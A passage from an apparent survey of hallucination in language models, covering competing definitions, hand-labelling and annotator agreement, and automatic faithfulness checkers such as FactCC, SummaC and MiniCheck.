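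Plain abstentions cause little disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat "I don't know" as a failure to be informative rather than a hallucination. Hedged wrong answers are harder to classify. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by having it add "I may be mistaken" to everything. Yona and colleagues' test is better in principle. It requires the uncertainty a model expresses to match its actual uncertainty, which an evaluator would need a way to measure.

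*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* makes a different objection, that a model that is wrong about the world may avoid a false statement by admitting doubt but will still fail at the task. This is true, but it is a reason to measure usefulness separately, not to call the hedged answer a hallucination.

#### Semantic illusion and confabulation

Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors into two types. An error is a semantic illusion if the model gets the answer right under some rephrasing of the question, and a confabulation if no rephrasing works. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

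"Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts that people with memory loss give to fill gaps, without intending to deceive. Some researchers want it to replace "hallucination". Others prefer "fabrication", which 40% of researchers chose in a study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) that Kim and colleagues cite. Neither word has a settled meaning. Huang and colleagues use "factual fabrication" for claims that nobody can verify, and *HalluLens* uses "confabulating" for the answer about the bookshop, without testing any rephrasings.

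The labelling procedure works as follows.

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, there is nothing to label.
2. Ask again using about ten rephrasings that give no hints. The full version also varies the instructions and settings such as temperature.
3. If any answer is right, label the question a semantic illusion.
4. If none is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, label it expressed uncertainty.
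5. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, label it a confabulation.

Kim and colleagues recommend ten rephrasings because the resulting labels agreed well with those from 30 (a kappa of about 0.8). Distinguishing semantic illusions from confabulations could save effort. A semantic illusion, where the model can produce the right answer, may need only a change of prompt, while a confabulation probably calls for outside information or more training. In their tests, existing methods did correct semantic illusions more often than confabulations.

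The procedure does not quite match the definition. If the model first says "I don't know" and then answers a rephrased question correctly, step 3 labels the question a semantic illusion, a type of hallucination, even though the model never said anything false. But if the model confidently gives a wrong answer, then says "I don't know" to one rephrasing and never answers correctly, step 4 does not count the original error as a hallucination.

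This greatly affects the results. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. They then added one more variant, an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Label | Without the added instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations became expressed uncertainty. Under the definition, that can happen without any change in the answers to the original questions.

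A right answer on one attempt may also be luck. Questions labelled as semantic illusions had a median success rate of 17% across 30 rephrasings for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model guessing independently among ten equally likely answers would have a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The researchers checked that their rephrasings did not give the answer away, but this does not rule out guessing. It would be safer to report how many rephrasings succeeded, not just whether any did.

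#### What researchers mean by the word

The audit by Kim and colleagues, which covered papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, shows which definitions compete with theirs.

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to the supplied text | 21% |
| Output inconsistent with itself | 4% |

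These categories are rough. The audit files *HalluLens* under "any factual error", though the paper argues that a factual error need not be a hallucination. None of the four categories fits a definition based on training data. The 35% also includes papers that require an error only to be plausible. A hedged answer can be plausible, so the share of papers whose definitions exclude hedged errors may be smaller.

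Nearly all of the 24 first authors in the accompanying survey wanted to separate hallucination from uncertainty, but that doesn't mean they agreed that hedged errors are never hallucinations. Few had made the distinction in their own work, so published hallucination rates may include hedged answers.

The 24 authors also chose which features matter most for classifying hallucinations. Nineteen picked whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, and 75% picked whether the error comes from training or from the way the model generates text. Far fewer picked the type of task. That is understandable for people trying to fix hallucinations, but the task largely determines what an evaluator can check an answer against.

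### What recent surveys add

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly combine the older standards, sometimes overlooking conflicts between them. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define intrinsic hallucination as a contradiction of the source document. But in their example, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model answers Charles Dickens. There is no source document, so they compare the answer with a "ground truth" instead.

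Their example of an extrinsic hallucination names the right author and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. They call this detail extrinsic because the ground truth doesn't include it, even though it may be true. If the ground truth is only a name, every further detail counts as a hallucination, and longer answers will do worse. Their distinction between hallucination and creativity is more useful. A prompt for a short story asks the model to invent things, so it does not belong in a test of hallucination.

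Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with "training data or reality". The Tokyo answer agrees with the training data but conflicts with reality, so it is unclear under this definition whether the answer is an extrinsic hallucination.

Cossio also sets out a formal definition from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The definition compares a model h with a function f that gives the only correct output for each prompt s. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of training i, there is some prompt for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s). The earlier paper proves that every computable model hallucinates in this sense, by constructing a function f that disagrees with the model. The proof doesn't show how often a model errs on questions that people actually ask. The definition is also a poor basis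 for counting errors, because f allows only one output per prompt. A correct answer in different words would count as a hallucination, and so would "I don't know" unless f gave that response.

The two 2026 surveys do not resolve the disagreement either. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines hallucination as unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", which leaves open what the information must be faithful to. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort hallucinations by whether they arise from the data, training or text generation. Developers can use these categories to look for fixes, but an evaluator who sees only a wrong answer usually can't tell which of the three produced it.

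### Matching the standard to the use

No single standard suits every purpose, and most of the disputes above become easier once the evaluator has said what the measurement is for.

| Purpose | Compare the output with | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Checking summaries, or answers based on a supplied document | The document | Contradictions and unsupported additions, separately |
| Checking answers that people will rely on | Current, reliable evidence about the world | False claims, including outdated ones, with unverifiable claims listed separately |
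| Finding out whether a model invents things it never learned | Its training data, if available, or questions about things that do not exist | Claims with no basis in the training data |
| Finding out whether users get a warning | Evidence about the world | Confident errors, hedged errors and abstentions, separately |
| Choosing between a new prompt and new information | Known answers, over several rephrasings | How often the model gets each question right |

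The second row is the relevant one for most readers of a published hallucination rate. Someone who asks about the Olympics wants to know where they took place, and a wrong answer misleads them whether it came from old training data or has no basis in the data. The training-data standard is mainly useful to developers, who can inspect the data and need to know what kind of fix to make.

Even "the facts" must be defined before anyone can check a claim against them. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* recommends a limited, versioned reference, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines, and a stated rule for resolving conflicts between sources. The date matters as much as the source. A checker using a 2023 snapshot would accept Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, but one using a 2025 snapshot would mark that answer false.

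## Labelling hallucinations by hand

Before anyone can test a detector, people have to decide which statements in a set of outputs are hallucinated. They usually read each output next to its source document and mark whatever the document does not support. Even trained readers miss some errors and disagree about others. How many they miss depends partly on how the organisers set up the task.

### Choosing the unit

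Annotators can label whole responses, sentences, claims or spans (runs of consecutive words). Here is how each choice works for the Harwick summary.

| Unit | Labels for the summary | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One: hallucinated | Gives no location or number of errors |
| Sentence | Three, all hallucinated | Hides the supported claim in the first sentence |
| Claim | Five, four of them unsupported | Someone must first split the text, and people split it differently |
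| Span | Marks on "at Mill Road", "built in 1931", "May" and the whole last sentence | Annotators disagree about where a span starts and ends |

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark hallucinated spans in nearly 18,000 responses. Two annotators working separately agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

Small units are still worth labelling if the budget allows, because researchers can combine their labels later but cannot split a label given to a larger unit. *CORTEX* (2026) tests a detector that scores individual tokens, but one of its two datasets had labels only for sentences. The researchers therefore had to treat every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated, including the correct ones.

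When researchers combine sentence labels into one label for the response, they usually keep the worst. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) did this for TRIVIA+, a set of answers based on supplied documents, some of them very long. The rule suits readers who want no errors at all, but it makes long responses more likely to be wrongly labelled as hallucinations. If an annotator wrongly flags 3% of sound sentences, a flawless ten-sentence response has a 26% chance of being labelled a hallucination (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

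### Writing guidelines and piloting them

Annotation guidelines need to specify what the definitions leave open, such as how much general knowledge annotators may use and how to label true information that is not in the source. For *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues told annotators that a response that contradicts what they know is still faithful if the passage supports it. Maynez and colleagues told annotators to ignore the quality of a summary and judge only whether it contained hallucinations.

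Some labelling questions come up only in the data. In part of RAGTruth, models wrote descriptions of restaurants and bars from database records. When a record had no value for a feature such as outdoor seating, some models wrote that the business didn't offer it. Niu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination, because the records normally used "No" or "False" when a business lacked a feature. They gave these spans their own tag, and additions that may be true another, so that anyone who disagrees can recalculate the results without relabelling.

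A pilot, in which annotators label a small batch before the real work starts, can expose problems with the material as well as the instructions. The *FaithBench* pilot used 30 summaries, each of a different passage. Many passages about sport used European sporting terms that the annotators didn't know, and other passages contradicted themselves, so no summary could be faithful to the whole passage. Bao and colleagues removed such passages, and later found more unsuitable ones that contained stray advertisements and image captions.

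### Using several annotators

Annotators still make many mistakes after training. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, checking their work and sending them detailed feedback. Afterwards, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

If annotators chose between two labels and their errors were unrelated, two who agreed would be right 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). TRIVIA+ had four labels, so two people should make the same mistake even less often. The lower figure therefore suggests that annotators tend to mislabel the same sentences, and adding annotators does little to correct mistakes that everyone makes.

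For the first third of TRIVIA+, the team added annotators only where they were needed:

1. Two annotators label each sentence.
2. If they disagree, two more label it.
3. If fewer than three of the four agree, another two label it, for a total of six.

For the rest, the team dropped the weakest annotators and had three people label everything. They identified the weakest annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, a 1979 statistical method that estimates each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key.

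### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more by comparing every pair. Suppose three people label the five Harwick claims as supported or unsupported, and agree on all of them except the venue of the vote, which only one person labels "supported". Only one of the three pairs agrees about that claim, so average agreement is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 0.867. They chose "supported" 4 times out of 15 and "unsupported" 11 times, so the agreement expected by chance is (4/15)² + (11/15)², or 0.609. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.867 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609), about 0.66. By a common convention, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement.

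Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its value here is 0.68. Its main advantage is that it still works when items have different numbers of annotators.

Two of the three annotators marked the venue claim as unsupported, so it counts as a hallucination under majority vote but not if the rule requires unanimity. The annotators could also discuss the claim, as FaithBench's annotators did, or pass it to another reviewer, as RAGTruth's did when two sets of marks differed considerably. How annotators' disagreements are resolved affects published hallucination rates more than readers might expect.

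### An early study of news summaries

Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three of their trained annotators had marked at least one of the same words as unsupported. They took 500 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the article's author, and collected summaries of the same articles from four systems, for a total of 2,500 pairs of article and summary. The annotators marked the unsupported spans in each summary as intrinsic or extrinsic (in the 2020 sense). Fleiss' kappa for individual words was between 0.67 and 0.73.

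| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, a transformer trained only on this task | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, a transformer first trained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| The journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

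The journalists' figure is so high because each of their summaries was the opening sentence of the story, which the dataset separates from the rest of the article. An opening sentence often gives a full name, a place or a date that the journalist then has no reason to repeat. The remaining text doesn't support those details, so annotators correctly marked them as extrinsic hallucinations. The journalists' summaries had far fewer intrinsic hallucinations than those of any system.

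The systems were trained on about 204,000 such pairs, so they also added background, as BART did, but they often lacked the information to get the details right.

The unanimity rule lowered these rates. Of the 2,000 system summaries, 1,869 (93%) had at least one marked hallucination and went on to a second round, but only about 77% had one under the unanimity rule. The difference is presumably due to summaries in which the three annotators did not all mark the same word.

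In the second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and web searches to judge whether each hallucinated summary was true. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of hallucinations from BertS2S, the best system, were erroneous. The share in their full results is slightly lower, at about 89%, because 73.1% of all BertS2S summaries were hallucinated and 7.8% were both hallucinated and true. For the other three systems, the share was between 93% and 97%. These percentages depend on the rule that a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was.

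The study also shows that counting by summary or by word can change which system appears to hallucinate more. Annotators found extrinsic hallucinations in 63.3% of PTGEN's summaries and 64.1% of BertS2S's. But PTGEN's hallucinated spans were longer, and annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for BertS2S.

#### Comparing automatic scores with the labels

Maynez and colleagues then used their labels to test the automatic scores available at the time. They calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship.

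| Automatic score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment: does the article entail the summary? | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1: words shared with the journalist's summary | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore: similarity in meaning to the journalist's summary | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering: does the article give the same answers as the summary? | 0.044 | 0.027 |

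ROUGE was the standard measure of summary quality, but it measures word overlap with a reference summary, regardless of whether the summary is true. The PTGEN summary that named "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as the new mayor of London scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Another system's summary correctly named Zac Goldsmith as the candidate and contained a much smaller error, but it scored only slightly higher, at 50.0.

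The question-answering score did worst because the program generated its questions from the summary, and they were often about the parts that were right. In one summary, a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". One question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the program found "coal" in the article and counted a match.

Even 0.431 is only a moderate correlation, but the entailment score still helped select more faithful summaries. When Maynez and colleagues used it to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone.

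### Labelling borderline cases

Forcing annotators to choose between "hallucinated" and "faithful" hides the cases where reasonable people disagree. Bao and colleagues therefore used three grades of hallucination in *FaithBench*, and divided the most serious grade in two. The examples below are adapted from their instructions to annotators.

| Grade | The passage | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
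| Benign: unsupported, but a reader would accept it | Tesla's Model S sells for $79,000 | Tesla makes the Model S |
| Unwanted, intrinsic: contradicts the passage | Someone ate a pizza | They threw it away |
| Unwanted, extrinsic: neither supported nor factual | Someone ordered a pizza | The pizza is tasty |

In the final version of *FaithBench*, ten models each summarised the same 75 passages, producing 750 summaries. The 2024 preprint had 66 passages, so its rates differ slightly. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, were current in 2024. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. At least two annotators labelled each summary and wrote down their reasons. When they selected words in a summary, their labelling tool highlighted the sentences in the passage that were closest in meaning.

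Even so, agreement between these experts was sometimes as low as zero when they worked alone. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, though Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their labels if they were confident. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for separating consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It was 0.679 with "benign" as a third category and 0.582 with "questionable" instead. These figures appear to describe the labels after discussion, so labels from one expert working alone would probably be less reliable.

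Existing detectors did badly on the same summaries. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing scores about 50%. They counted both unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, which checks claims one at a time | 62.3% |
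| o1-mini as a judge model | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o as a judge model | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small model built for this task | 52.0% |

The typical mistake for most detectors was to label an unwanted hallucination as consistent. RAGAS also dropped to 50.0% when Bao and colleagues scored it sentence by sentence, so it often didn't help find the error even when it classified the whole summary correctly.

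These scores are much lower than the same detectors would get on ordinary summaries, because *FaithBench* consists mainly of summaries on which five detectors, including GPT-4o and HHEM-2.1-Open, disagreed. When detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, so such a set guarantees many mistakes. *FaithBench* is useful for comparing detectors on hard cases, but not for estimating how often a detector will fail in normal use.

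### Hallucinations that annotators miss

Annotators can agree closely and still miss many errors. RAGTruth covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds material relevant to a request and puts it in the prompt. Its 17,790 responses come from six models and include answers to everyday questions, news summaries and business descriptions. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour.

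They sorted each hallucinated span into one of four types, according to whether it conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. In one example, the source recommends a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures at 24 to 30 weeks. A model wrote that the best pictures come at 20 to 32 weeks, which is an evident conflict. A subtle conflict might replace a word with one that implies something more serious.

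The annotators' 91.8% agreement on whole responses is high even after allowing for chance. If each annotator marked about 43% of responses as containing hallucinations, the same share as in the finished dataset, that agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83.

But later reviewers found many more hallucinations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that two annotators relabelled 408 of the responses and marked 865 spans, up from 86. Some of that increase could come from stricter rules or from splitting long spans into short ones. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 2,675 responses themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels recorded.

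Kappa cannot reveal this problem, because two annotators who both overlook a false detail in a long response count as agreeing. Incomplete labels also distort tests of detectors, because when a detector correctly flags an error the annotators missed, the test counts it as a false positive.

### Letting a model go first

Yu and colleagues saved time by having a model check the labels first. The model's judgement differed from the original label in 1,546 cases, and two of the researchers reviewed those independently. They left the remaining labels unchanged after inspecting a random sample of 70 and finding more than 98% of them accurate.

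In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read every article and summary, quoted the first hallucinated span they found, if any, and gave a reason. A summary became a candidate for human review whenever the two models and the original label did not all agree. Two of the researchers relabelled these summaries without seeing each other's decisions.

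| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed | 41 | 242 |
| Reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Changed to "hallucinated" | 16 | 56 |
| Changed to "consistent" | 6 | 22 |

The reviewers changed 22 of the 41 disputed labels in QAGS-C, or 9% of the whole dataset, and 78 of the 100 they reviewed in SummEval. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% for the same answers. Three experts had labelled each summary in the original datasets, so using several annotators did not ensure reliable labels.

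It is less clear whether the new labels are better. The reviewers could see the models' quotations and reasons, but the original labels came with no explanation. When both models called a summary hallucinated and the original label did not, the reviewers sided with the models in 43 of 44 cases. The models may have found real errors, which are easy to confirm once pointed out, or the reviewers may have been persuaded by a specific accusation with a reason attached. Atasoy and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who worked without the models' output, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

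However, when GPT-5 Mini alone labelled a summary consistent, the reviewers rejected that label in 18 of 19 cases. In those cases Gemini had quoted a supposed error, so the reviewers may again have favoured whichever side could point to something specific. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote of five, including the two models, decided the final label. Nobody reviewed the summaries for which both models' labels matched the original, so errors common to all three labels remain.

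There is good evidence from another task that people defer to a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label the themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. The majority of annotators who worked unaided chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, while the majority of those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them. Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 when measured against the assisted ones.

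Agreement also rose. All five annotators chose the same suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% when the interface had highlighted it in advance. A high kappa is therefore poor evidence of quality if everyone saw the same suggestions. The effect on hallucination labels may well be smaller, because identifying themes is more subjective than checking whether an article gives a date, and these annotators were crowdworkers rather than specialists. It is unlikely to be zero, given how much experts disagree about borderline cases.

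Using two models does not remove the risk. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models agreed with each other more than with human annotators, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than a second independent person's. The bias also affects tests of detectors. On TRIVIA+, a judge model given a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.929 against labels from a model, but 0.692 against the human labels Chen and colleagues collected.

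The simplest way to keep a model's answer from influencing annotators is to show it only after they have recorded their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about what a text reveals of its writer, did. A team labelling hallucinations can do the same, keep both the first and the revised label, and report how many changed. It should also hide the labelling model's output from some reviewers of disputed cases, and have people check a random sample of undisputed cases.

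## Checking a summary against its source automatically

People cannot check every summary a system writes, so researchers have looked for programs that can. Such a program usually takes the source document and either the summary or one claim from it, and returns a label or a score.

### Word overlap

ROUGE scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary and does not use the source document. Suppose the reference for the Harwick article is "Harwick council will close the Mill Road bridge and begin repairs in March." A summary that changes only "March" to "May" shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference, so it scores 0.92 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words. A correct summary in different words, "Councillors backed shutting the crossing, and work starts in March", scores 0.35. ROUGE penalizes a wrong month no more than a harmless synonym, because each counts as one mismatched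 word.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, add that a reference can contain details missing from the source. A summary that repeats those details then gets a higher ROUGE score. BERTScore usually relies on the same kind of reference. Both scores correlated only weakly with human labels of faithfulness in the 2020 study of BBC summaries.

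Word overlap between a summary and its source is a weak sign of whether the summary is accurate. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested it on 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained errors that ChatGPT had added deliberately. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, had an AUROC of 0.563, little better than random scoring. One altered fact barely changes the overlap when the rest of a long summary is faithful.

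### Entailment classifiers and FactCC

Entailment is much closer to what a checker needs to measure. If an article supports a summary, a classifier trained to recognise entailment should give the pair a high entailment probability.

Early attempts to check summaries automatically failed. In one test, an off-the-shelf classifier sorted consistent summaries from inconsistent ones with 52% accuracy. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure to a mismatch in length, because these classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences but applied to longer texts. It gives an example in which a classifier assigned a 0.91 probability that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

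Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier on whole documents instead. Their checker, FactCC, takes a document and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Human labels were scarce, so they generated the training examples automatically:

1. Pick a random sentence from a document and label it consistent.
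2. Translate it into another language and back, which produces a paraphrase, and label that consistent too.
3. Negate a sentence, or swap a name, number or pronoun, and label the result inconsistent.

From the Harwick article, step 3 might produce "Repairs will not begin in March" or a vote of "2 to 2".

These errors cover a narrow range. The replacement names and numbers come from the same document, so the training examples include none from outside it, such as the date in "built in 1931". The consistent examples also stay close to a single source sentence, and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that FactCC fails on summaries that reword the source heavily. Laban and colleagues measured FactCC's balanced accuracy at 75.9% on its own developers' test set but 57.6% on the BBC summaries from 2020. *FactGraph* (2022)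 pooled human labels from several datasets because synthetic errors suited newer summarisers poorly.

### Checking with questions

QAGS (2020) and QuestEval (2021) break the check into questions:

1. One model writes questions from the summary, such as "When do repairs begin?"
2. Another model answers each question from the summary ("May") and from the article ("March").
3. The program compares the two answers and lowers the score when they differ.

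A mismatch shows where the error is, which a single entailment probability does not. QuestEval also generates questions from the source document to detect what the summary omits. But the questions can miss the error, as they did with the coal mine summary. The method is also slow. Laban and colleagues measured QuestEval at about 23 documents a minute and FactCC at 13,900 on the same hardware.

### SummaC and the problem with averages

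Laban and colleagues returned to entailment classifiers and gave them the kind of input they had learned from. SummaC splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest score from any source sentence. It then averages these over the summary:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of sentences in the summary.

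With invented probabilities, the Harwick summary might give this matrix.

| | Voted at Mill Road to close the bridge, built in 1931 | Repairs begin in May | Residents opposed the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 (the vote) | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Article sentence 2 (repairs) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| **Maximum** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.17, a suitably low score for a summary with something wrong in every sentence.

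Now suppose only the month is wrong: "Harwick council voted to close the Mill Road bridge. The vote was 7 to 2. Repairs begin in May."

| | Voted to close the bridge | The vote was 7 to 2 | Repairs begin in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 (the vote) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Article sentence 2 (repairs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| **Maximum** | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The average is now 0.66, so the summary passes if the cut-off is 0.5. Adding a fourth sentence, "The vote took place on Tuesday", with a maximum of 0.97, would raise the average to 0.74 without correcting anything.

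Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would give 0.04 and expose the error. But when Laban and colleagues tried this, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, probably because classifiers sometimes give a sound sentence a low score, and one such mistake then gives the whole summary a low score. Faujdar and Kadvani also found that averaging ranked summaries better (an AUROC of 0.683, against 0.633 for the minimum), though the minimum had the higher F1. It makes sense to keep the individual sentence scores, use the average to compare systems, and read the lowest-scoring sentences to find errors.

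A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a learned weighting of all the scores for a summary sentence. It still averages over sentences, so a summary with one bad sentence can score well. Laban and colleagues compared both versions with earlier methods on six sets of labelled news summaries.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment on the whole document | 61.3% | 6,200 |
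| FactCC | 62.8% | 13,900 |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 23 |
| SummaC, maximum then average | 72.1% | 435 |
| SummaC, learned weighting | 74.4% | 433 |

The improvement came from the classifier's training data as well as from splitting the text. Scoring by sentence raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% with a classifier trained on a standard set of sentence pairs. When the classifier was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, the simpler version of SummaC scored 72.1% whether or not it split the texts. Better training data could apparently produce much of the same gain as splitting, and later researchers concentrated on improving the data.

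### Small trained checkers

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, scores how well a document supports a claim. It has 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks.

Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCheck*, needed less than 1% as many examples. They argued that earlier checkers overlooked some of the facts in a claim and struggled to combine evidence from several sentences, so they created examples that require both skills:

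1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For the fact that the council approved the closure, these might be "Closing the bridge needed six votes" and "Seven councillors voted to close it".
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
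4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, this becomes an unsupported example.

A second procedure starts with real documents and removes one sentence at a time. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult entailment pairs. The model trained on this data returns a probability that the document supports the claim. In a usage example that Tang published with the code, it returns 0.98 for one claim, which it labels supported, and 0.007 for another, which it labels unsupported.

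#### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

To compare checkers, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact, and later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the eleven datasets, so the 16,371 test claims from RAGTruth count no more than the 358 from WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims with their citations. Only four of the datasets consist entirely of summaries, so anyone choosing a checker for summaries should look at those four scores as well as the average.

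In 2024, MiniCheck scored 74.7% on the original ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 as a judge, 70.4% for AlignScore and 67.9% for the simpler version of SummaC. Running the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Tang and colleagues also found that splitting claims into separate facts before checking them made little difference to accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points at twice the cost, and MiniCheck's fell by 1.4 points. Splitting still shows which part of a sentence is unsupported, so it can be worth doing if someone has to correct the summary.

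#### Checkers that explain themselves

Many newer checkers also give reasons for their labels. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained *HalluGuard* to justify each label by citing the document. They created claims from web pages, had a large and a small model assess each claim, and trained HalluGuard to prefer the larger model's answer.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write brief reasoning before its label. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate the reasoning for the training examples and kept only those where its label matched the human label.

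| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Output | LLM-AggreFact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (2023) | 355 million | 4.7 million | Score | 70.4% (ten datasets) |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 770 million | 35,000 | Probability | 74.7% (ten datasets) |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | 7 billion | 35,000 | Probability | 77.4% |
| HalluGuard (2025) | 4 billion | 75,000 | Label and justification | 75.7% |
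| ThinknCheck (2026) | 1 billion | 24,000 | Reasoning and label | 78.1% |

ThinknCheck's score is not quite comparable with the others because its training examples came from LLM-AggreFact's development set, which draws on the same datasets as the test set. On scientific claims from another dataset, its balanced accuracy was 64.7%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 50%, the same as guessing.

Rao and colleagues attribute most of ThinknCheck's performance to its written reasoning, because a version trained to give only the label scored 57.5%. But MiniCheck, which is slightly smaller and writes no reasoning, scored 74.7%, so not every small checker needs to write out its reasoning.

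Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, put more effort into filtering. A larger model wrote explanations for 52,000 examples. The researchers kept the 28,000 that had a correct label, had an explanation that made that label more likely, and helped with a varied set of other cases. They then rewarded FaithLens for correct labels and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct label. Such explanations can help a reader find the error, but they do not necessarily reveal how the checker reached its decision.

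### Judge models

A judge model needs no special training for the task. The evaluator gives it the source document and the summary, and asks whether the document supports the summary. The judge can label the summary as a whole, or list its claims and label each one.

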